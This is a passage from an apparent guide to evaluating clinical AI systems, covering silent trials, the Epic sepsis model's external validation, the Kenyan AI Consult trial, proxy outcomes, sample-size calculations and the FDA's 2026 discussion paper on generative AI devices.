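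The assistant's most dangerous error is failing to flag an emergency. The service should plant some of these errors in the ordinary queue, after the nurses have seen enough correct outputs to trust the assistant. The nurses should know that the study includes errors but not where they are. The service should compare how often nurses recognise these emergencies with how often they do so when the same patients call and no software is involved. It should report this result separately, because the assistant will miss many more emergencies in the study than it would in real use.

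The pass rule should have two parts, both fixed in advance. Nurses with the assistant must send at least as many emergencies to hospital as nurses without it, within a stated margin, and they must not become appreciably worse at recognising the emergencies it misses. For both parts, the whole confidence interval should lie on the acceptable side of the margin. The service should also score the assistant alone on the same cases. That score does not count towards the decision, but if nurses with the assistant do not meet the pass rule, it helps show whether the fault lies in the assistant's output or in how nurses use it.

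Such a study can rule out only a large deterioration. Suppose nurses wrongly reassure 5% of callers with flagged emergencies, with or without the assistant. To have a 90% chance of ruling out a ten-point increase, the service needs about 100 simulated emergencies in each condition. With five false alarms for every emergency, that means 600 calls per condition, or 100 hours on the phone at ten minutes each. But a ten-point increase would mean 190 more patients wrongly reassured each year, far more than the 40 the assistant is supposed to save. Ruling out a two-point increase would take about 2,500 emergencies per condition, which is more than the line receives in a year.

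## Testing the system at the site where it will be used

In a silent trial, the triage assistant runs on live cases from the out-of-hours line, with its output hidden from the nurses. This can show how the assistant will handle real messages and whether they will reach it intact, which tests using actors with scripted symptoms cannot.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of an AI model at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, it had an AUROC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on new patients while the doctors treated them as usual. On these patients, its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

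The model flagged all 523 kidneys as blocked, including the 387 that were not. This gave it a sensitivity of 100%, so it would have passed a threshold based only on sensitivity.

The new patients were younger than the original ones, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and many of the new ones had come straight from PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84. After the team retrained the model on both sets of patients, it reached 0.92 in a second silent trial.

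The second trial also shows that a subgroup check can mean little when the subgroup has few cases. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but the trial included only six blocked kidneys in girls. The exact interval for six out of six runs from 54% to 100%.

### Steps for the triage line

The service can run its own silent trial as follows:

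1. Connect the assistant to the live messages, using the version that will go into service and only the information it will have at that moment. Log every message that arrives late or incomplete and every one that gets no result.
2. Hide the output from everyone who gives care. The service should decide beforehand what to do if the assistant flags a patient whom the nurses have put in the ordinary queue. A clinician outside the team could check these flags the same day and step in if someone is in clear danger.
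3. Collect the true answers for unflagged patients as well as flagged ones. Hospital admissions will reveal most emergencies, and clinicians can review a random sample of the other contacts. The 409 emergencies in the earlier test plan would take about 11 weeks to arrive.
4. Compare the results with the developer's figures, after checking that both use the same definition of an emergency and count predictions made at the same stage.
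5. Count the flags per day. The expected average of 32 a day is also the most the nurses can manage, so chance alone would push the number above their limit on nearly half of all days, even if demand were the same all year.
6. Check results by age, language and the route by which messages arrive, and report how many emergencies each group contains.
7. Apply the decision rule that the service wrote before the trial. It can move on to a live test, fix a fault and repeat the trial on new cases, or stop.

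Hospitals already use results from on-site testing to make practical decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes an NHS evaluation in which staff first ran a chest X-ray system silently, then used the findings to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents.

A silent trial cannot measure how a system's output affects anyone, because nobody acts on it. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that such a trial can test accuracy, reliability and speed on incoming cases but cannot directly show that a system saves pathologists work. The mammography software that failed to improve screening might well have passed a silent trial, since it did mark cancers.

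There is also no agreed way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that terms and reporting varied widely and that no formal guidance existed. If a vendor says its product passed a silent trial, the buyer still has to ask what the trial measured.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model that turned out to be much less accurate than its developer had reported. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, using data already in the record. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

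*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and only about one in eight of these involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts might have sped up treatment for roughly one in 38 alerted patients.

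Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful. A hospital could not have learned this from the developer's AUROC alone.

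Results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. In one of the included studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals and was lowest at the two with the most sepsis. Local testing can also produce results close to the developer's. Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 at Epic's own sites.

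These sepsis results are now history for hospitals that have upgraded. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It beat the old version at every site. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases:

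| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, old version to new | 0.82 (new) | 0.85 (new) | 0.90 (new) | 0.92 (new) |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no reliable score came in time | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

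The old version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second row shows why a hospital cannot rely on another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The last row matters because the new version gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. If the patients who developed sepsis during that time count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory.

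Alerts remain a burden on staff, and their apparent accuracy depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. At Michigan, staff would have to handle about eight alerts for each one followed by sepsis at any later time in the stay, but 69 for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

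Wong and colleagues report that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

### Clues left by a doctor's suspicion

A model can also score well by detecting that doctors already suspect the disease. A doctor who is worried about sepsis orders a blood culture, the order appears in the record, and the model raises its risk score. The alert is correct but gives the doctor no new information.

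Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this in the first Epic model, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
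| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance in the last row, which covers the situation where an early warning is most useful. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered something before the patient met the formal criteria, so the second row still includes many predictions made after a doctor had become suspicious.

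Doctors' suspicion of sepsis doesn't explain the whole fall in the Epic model's AUROC. Records contain less information early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, by 15 points against 9, which fits their explanation that the model relied partly on doctors' actions. Epic replied that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

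Standard checks for data leakage will not find this problem, because they look for information recorded after the prediction, such as a discharge code. The blood culture order was already in the record when the model made its prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and proposes that, before deployment, a hospital ask whether the information the model's performance depends on exists when staff most need help, and whether anyone has tested the model where that information is different or missing.

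The second question is especially important for hospitals with few staff. Yang, Jiao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models given only administrative data and the care team's activity did almost as well as published models that used full records. A model that depends on the care team's activity may be weakest in hospitals where overstretched doctors order tests late, and those hospitals have the most to gain from a warning.

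A silent trial can test whether the system identifies patients before doctors suspect a problem. The hospital chooses a sign of suspicion in advance, such as the first order for a blood culture, and counts only the scores that came before it. It then repeats the analysis with other signs, because some orders are routine and a doctor may be worried for hours before ordering anything. Staff must not see the system's alerts during the trial, because the alerts would prompt orders.

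The new Epic model does much better on this kind of test. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the model's AUROC fell by just one to three points, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But their definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected would not count as a case. The study therefore can't show whether the model finds patients whom doctors miss altogether.

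The alerts were also live during the study. They may have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that made a patient count as septic, which would make the alerts look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change after the launch, so this effect was probably small.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Practical conditions at a clinic can keep a system from matching its laboratory results, even when the model works as designed. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease had performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. They reported in 2020 that the software rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too poor to grade.

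Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, which led to dim photographs. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which for some meant a long journey and time off work. On slow connections, each image could take 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened about 100 patients instead of 200.

A silent trial would have revealed the rejected images and slow uploads within days, but not how patients felt about an unnecessary referral.

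The software later did well in Thailand. In a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, it had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease and a specificity of 95.4%. The retina specialists who reviewed the images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) lists validation in four countries for the system, now called ARDA, but no published evidence from after its market release. The early failure is therefore a poor guide to the current product, though IDx-DR's results in Germany show that unreadable photographs are still a problem for such software.

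### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

A silent trial is harder to score for a chatbot that answers doctors' questions, because many of the questions have no single correct answer. An alternative is to learn from users' reactions once the system is live. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, did this with an LLM built into the health records of an academic medical center. They trained a simple model to predict, before the LLM answered, whether the user would give the answer a thumbs down.

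With only the text of the query, the predictor's AUROC was about 0.62. Adding the user's profession and department and which LLM would answer raised it to 0.719 over 19 weeks of new queries. This is evidence that the same kind of answer can suit one department but not another, which a benchmark average would not show.

However, only 1,196 of the 74,729 interactions (1.6%) had a rating. Residents used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it far more readily. A thumbs down can also mean that a correct answer was too long, and a clinician who doesn't notice an error may give a thumbs up. The predictions could help a hospital decide which answers need an extra check, but a low rejection rate would not show that the answers are safe.

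### Hospitals too small to run a test

Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them locally. This is partly because a silent trial requires money, engineers to connect the system, and clinicians to establish the true answers. Suppliers also replace models quickly. In *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) found only four studies of LLMs in routine care up to April 2025, and warn that newer models appear before hospitals have evaluated the old ones.

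Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year and sepsis in 3% of them has 60 cases. If a model caught 60% of these, a full year of testing would measure its sensitivity only to within about 12 percentage points either way. Requiring every hospital to run a complete silent trial would therefore keep even good systems out of small hospitals, but skipping local testing altogether would put their patients at risk from systems that perform poorly there.

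One proposed answer is a shared testing service, in which a central team writes the analysis and each hospital runs it on its own records, returning only the totals. Wong and colleagues worked similarly, analysing four health systems separately without sharing patient data. Ten hospitals of the size above would together have 600 cases a year, enough to narrow the margin to about four points.

A figure pooled across hospitals could still be wrong for any one of them, as the range across Patel and colleagues' nine hospitals shows. Large teaching hospitals are the most likely to host a testing service, and their patients often differ from those of a rural hospital. In Wong and colleagues' study, the new Epic model did worse at the two specialist centres than in the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. A service should therefore group hospitals with similar patients and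 report each hospital's results as well as the pooled figure.

A small hospital can still check the connection itself, because it takes only a few cases to reveal a serious fault. The Toronto kidney model was supposed to clear 69% of healthy kidneys. Working properly, it would have flagged five healthy kidneys in a row only about three times in a thousand, so the first few scans would have been enough to reveal a problem.

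## Measuring what happens to patients

A system that works on live cases may still not help patients, because staff can ignore its advice and the decisions it changes may not affect recovery. Researchers have to follow the patients to find out. The fullest evidence of this kind for LLMs comes from Kenya, where researchers have published a benchmark, a study of clinicians' errors and a randomised trial, all in primary care. The study and the trial took place at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

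### Five LLMs and 51 doctors on written cases

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau et al., 2026) compared advice from five LLMs and 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written each one. For following guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the LLMs between 4.25 and 4.72. For including all critical information, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the LLMs at least 4.16. Every LLM would therefore have passed a threshold of 4 on either measure, although the doctors' average scores were well below it.

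The design of the comparison favoured the LLMs. They were instructed to answer as a professor of primary health care, while the doctors wrote by hand what they would tell a nurse. The doctors' median answer was 100 words, compared with 377 to 1,015 for the LLMs. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience.

The benchmark did not strictly predict the trial either, because Mwaniki and colleagues ran it after the trial had stopped enrolling patients and did not include GPT-4o, the model used in the trial. But a vendor would show a health service this kind of result, so it is useful to know what happened when clinicians used a similar model with patients.

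### Fewer errors in the records

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the record as the clinical officer fills it in and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a critical concern, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. OpenAI, which supplied the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

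Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Achieving these reductions took some management effort. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could be chance, and many officers left red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached them and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. By the end, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 20% of visits, compared with 40% for the other group, where the software recorded alerts but did not display them.

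Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but more than 60% did not answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

### The randomised trial

The trial began four days after that rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's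 group.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the LLM and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. A ratio below 1 means the event was less common with the LLM.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
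| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Incorrect antimalarial prescribing | 0.76 | 0.17 to 3.43 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |

The notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were clearly better with the LLM. Prescribing hardly changed, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost to run.

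Officers used much less of the advice than they could have. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, unlike Penda in the earlier rollout. The trial is therefore a fair test for a clinic that would introduce AI Consult without incentives, but it may understate what the tool can do in a clinic that pushes its staff to use it.

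Some of the control officers had probably learned from the tool already, since an earlier version had been available in all 16 clinics in 2024. Korom and colleagues found such learning among officers with AI Consult, whose share of visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35% during the rollout. If the learning lasted, the trial compared officers who had the tool with some who already knew part of its advice.

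### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

A slightly larger share of patients failed treatment with the LLM, which gives a raw odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 points the other way. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates, as in this made-up example:

| | Failures without the LLM | Failures with the LLM |
|---|---|---|
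| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The LLM reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic but appears to increase them overall, because most of the patients it is used for attend the clinic where failures are more common.

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their data, but the most likely reason is that clinics' patients were split unevenly between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the LLM group and 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The researchers assigned officers rather than patients to the groups, and with only about six officers per clinic, chance can easily put most of a clinic's patients in one group.

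The adjusted figure is the better guide because it mainly compares patients within the same clinic, but its favourable direction depends on a statistical model. The trial also lost contact with 61 patients in the LLM group and 29 in the control group. They made up under 1% of all patients, but each group had only about 100 failures, so ten more failures among the missing patients would have mattered.

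### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The confidence interval for treatment failure ranges from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to 1 more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the tool could be doing anything from preventing 5,200 failures a year to causing 400. If the best estimate is right, each prevented failure costs about $8 in LLM fees. A service that took "no significant difference" to mean "useless" might therefore reject a tool that prevents failures at low cost.

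But the best estimate is probably too favourable. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, while treatment failed for only 2% of the trial's control patients. Most errors evidently made no visible difference within two weeks. One reason, according to trial researcher Alastair Denniston in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. If treatment failures fell only in proportion to treatment errors, they would fall by 13%, not the 23% that the odds ratio suggests. The effect could be larger if the tool mainly prevents serious errors.

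A trial of this size could not have detected a 13% reduction. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *D* × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the event rates without and with the system. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. *D* allows for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and Agweyu and colleagues assumed a value of 1.5. For both groups together, the formula gives:

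| Reduction to detect | Treatment failure (2% without the LLM) | Death or hospital admission (0.35% without the LLM) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,900 | 40,200 |
| 25% | 32,400 | 188,000 |
| 13% | 128,000 | 742,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, the effect in the first row. They cite simulations, run after the first results came in, in which detecting modest differences in rare events required more than 100,000 patients. The trial's partners decided not to extend it.

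Rare harms are just as hard to exclude. Agweyu and colleagues call LLM assistance "safe" in the trial's abstract, and independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to it. But by the rule of three, even with no such harm in 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,560, or some 250 patients a year across Penda's clinics. The interval for death or hospital admission also includes almost double the odds with LLM assistance. In their discussion, Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't establish equal safety, which would have required a pre-planned non-inferiority test.

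An average close to zero can also hide benefits to some patients and harm to others. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from the 2024 version of AI Consult. The LLM gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and some of that advice appeared in the officer's final notes in 67 of those cases. In 118 records, the advice led the officer to reduce or remove a risk in the original notes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice, but 67 cases are too few to be reassuring about severe harm.

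### When a convenient measure stands in for health

Note quality is a proxy outcome, a measure that stands in for the result that matters. Researchers use proxies because they change sooner and more often than deaths or hospital admissions, so a study can be smaller. But a proxy is useful only if improving it also improves the outcome, and a correlation between the two does not show that it does. For example, careful clinicians may write good notes and also have healthier patients, but software that improves a careless clinician's notes will not necessarily make that clinician more careful with patients.

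Notes are an especially weak proxy when evaluating a tool like AI Consult, which comments on the notes directly and lets officers copy in its suggestions. Korom and colleagues also had two of OpenAI's models rate the records, and both models' ratings generally showed larger improvements than the physicians' did. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because an LLM had helped shape the notes that another LLM was rating.

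A proxy can even reward bad care. Patients in the same study were less likely to seek care outside Penda if a physician had judged some of their medicines inappropriate (7.9%) than if all were appropriate (12.3%). Many had presumably come for a prescription and were content once they got one. A clinic that measured success by how few patients went elsewhere would encourage its staff to hand out unnecessary antibiotics.

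*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on the same patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from an LLM. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The LLM never affected anyone's treatment, so the study tested the health workers' decisions rather than patient outcomes.

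The verdict depended on who gave it:

| Judge | Effect of the LLM |
|---|---|
| Health workers, after each visit | Helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| University doctors, from the notes of 59 patients | Share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points |
| Clinic doctors, on the same 59 patients | Fell by 4 points, which could be chance |
| Clinic doctors, on 450 patients | Fell by 1 point, which could be chance |

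The clinic doctors had found errors in 64% of the original plans, so there was plenty to improve. Laboratory tests supported the doctors' view. With the LLM, health workers ordered slightly fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that did. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that moved their plan closer to the doctor's.

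Where the clinic doctors and the university doctors disagree, either group could be right. They seem to disagree mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The university doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the clinic doctors, having met the patients, may have had good reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work. A study would have to follow those patients for years to find out.

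Some proxies have been tested in this way. Earlier trials showed that lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes, so a study of an AI tool for that condition could reasonably measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. Raman and colleagues note that evidence for such a link has to come from existing research or a new trial. The Kenyan trial tracked diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, which are closer to a proven benefit than note quality is, and neither improved detectably.

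### Trials with better results

Other studies have found benefits, most clearly where the outcome measured was close to the system's task. Artsi and colleagues describe a trial by Wan and colleagues that randomly assigned 2,164 outpatients in China to reception by a nurse alone or by a nurse with an LLM. Patients in the LLM group had to repeat their questions in 3.2% of cases, compared with 14.4% in the other group. They were also more satisfied, which is a poor proxy for health but close to the purpose of a reception desk.

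Artsi and colleagues also describe a study by Habicht and colleagues of 244 people in group therapy in the UK. The dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower among those who used a GPT-4 support tool than among those who used ordinary worksheets. More of the tool's users also recovered, which is an outcome patients care about. However, the study was observational, so people who were already more motivated may have been more likely to use the tool. Only 19.3% were still engaging with it by the sixth week. Among AI systems other than LLMs, the MASAI mammography trial remains the strongest positive example.

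Researchers' choice of which patients to compare can also make a weak result look strong. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, discusses a randomised trial of an AI stethoscope that doctors seldom used. The researchers compared about half of the patients examined with the device to similar patients in the control group and found large differences, including nearly twice the rate of diagnosed heart valve disease. But this comparison was not randomised, because doctors had chosen whom to examine, perhaps because they already suspected a problem. The device may well help when doctors use it, and a trial that got them to use it could test whether it does.

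A trial can miss real benefits to individual patients. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that AI Consult prompted a clinical officer to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, his cold would probably still have cleared up, and a 14-day follow-up could have recorded the visit as a success. One story can't show how often this happens, but it shows that two weeks is a short time to look for the benefits of a better diagnosis.

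### When to demand a randomised trial

A health service should demand a randomised trial if a system will influence decisions about serious conditions for many patients and nobody has shown that the measures it improves lead to better health. The triage assistant on the out-of-hours line meets both criteria. Software that drafts appointment letters for a doctor to correct does not, since the doctor can see most of its mistakes and researchers can count the rest in a user study.

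The trial must also include enough emergencies to detect the improvement the service wants. The line's nurses miss 7% of emergencies, and the service wants the assistant to reduce this to 5%. If a computer randomly decides for each message whether the assistant takes part, patients are assigned individually, so *D* is about 1 and the formula gives 2,200 emergencies per group. The line would need more than two years to collect all 4,400. Five services of the same size could do it together in a little over five months. None of them could measure an effect on deaths, and it would be unreasonable to withhold the assistant until somebody did.

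A common objection to trials is that they are slow, so a model may be obsolete before the results appear. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o and came out in June 2026, when much better models were available. But enrolling the patients took only 12 weeks, and publication took another 11 months. A service running its own trial can act on the results without waiting for publication. Findings about people and working methods, such as how often officers ignored good advice, also stay relevant for longer, because these change more slowly than models do.

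When outcomes take many years to appear, or a condition is so rare that even a national trial would include few cases, a service has to rely on a proven proxy and on monitoring after launch. The same applies to minor software updates, because repeating a trial for each one would be wasteful unless the update changes what the system advises or how staff use it.

### Randomising the order of a rollout

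Random assignment costs very little. Penda was introducing AI Consult anyway, and it created a comparison group by drawing lots to decide which officers got it first. At that study's enrollment rate, the clinics could have supplied the 128,000 visits in the table in about eight months. Finding out what happened to every patient is the expensive part. Penda's routine calls reached fewer than 40% of patients, whereas the trial's research staff lost track of fewer than 1%. A larger study could keep costs down by using hospital records for admissions and deaths, and phoning only a random sample of patients about their symptoms.

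A staggered rollout, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge trial, suits an organisation that wants every site to have the system eventually. For example, a region with four call centres could introduce the triage assistant at one centre each month, in random order, until all four have it. Staff and equipment are rarely ready everywhere at once, so the region loses little time by staggering the start.

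The analysis has to compare centres within the same month. Suppose the assistant lowers the share of emergencies missed from 7% to 5%, but winter illness then raises it by two percentage points everywhere. Each centre would miss 7% both before the launch and after it, so a before-and-after comparison would show no benefit. In a winter month when only two centres have the assistant, those two would miss 7% and the others 9%, so comparing them would show the benefit.

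With only four centres, one unusual site can distort the result, so the design works better with many small units, such as teams of nurses. The supplier must also keep the model unchanged throughout, or the first and last sites will be testing different products. No comparison group remains once the last site has switched, so if the benefits may take a year to appear, the region should leave a longer gap between the first sites and the last.

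## Matching the evidence required to the risk of the use

Five triage services can reasonably pool their patients for one trial, but a hospital that required a trial of every AI product would spend much of its research budget on low-risk software, such as tools that draft letters. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, gives the agency's most detailed ideas so far for matching evidence to risk. It covers devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound and includes LLMs. It is a discussion paper, not policy or draft guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the ideas. Hospitals can still use them to decide what evidence to request from vendors.

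### How independently the system acts, and what an error costs

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring describe four positions on it:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack.
2. It directs someone to act, for example by strongly recommending emergency care.
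3. It takes action under a health professional's supervision.
4. It takes action alone.

The other axis is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both are equally autonomous. Providing information can also rank high. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, cites telling people whether their chest pain needs an emergency department or how to adjust their insulin. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low.

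A developer cannot lower the risk just by rewording a chatbot's output. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may leave an output just as directive. A chat can also begin with general information and drift into instructions, so evaluators would have to judge the chatbot on realistic conversations. Sending people to hospital unnecessarily counts as harm, so a chatbot can't earn a good safety rating by telling everyone to go.

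A use's risk ranking also depends on who receives the output. A specialist may spot an error that a generalist or a patient would miss, but nobody can easily check a measurement that software has extracted from a signal. The FDA is therefore considering a higher risk ranking for such measurements, even when the software only reports a number.

The grid is still vague enough that two people could place the same product in different positions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out a larger gap. The FDA proposes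 to scale the evidence with the risk but does not state how much evidence each region of the grid requires or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

### Testing the finished product

The FDA would assess the product that users receive, including its instructions, search tools, safeguards and interface, not only the underlying model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that a general model's benchmark results are unlikely to show that a device built on it is competent. This matters to buyers because vendors often quote the model's exam score.

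The first stage would be benchmarking, in which developers choose from ten elements according to the intended use and its risk. Innolitics lists what the FDA would want testers to examine:

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Delay as a case worsens, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, drift in long conversations, excessive refusals |
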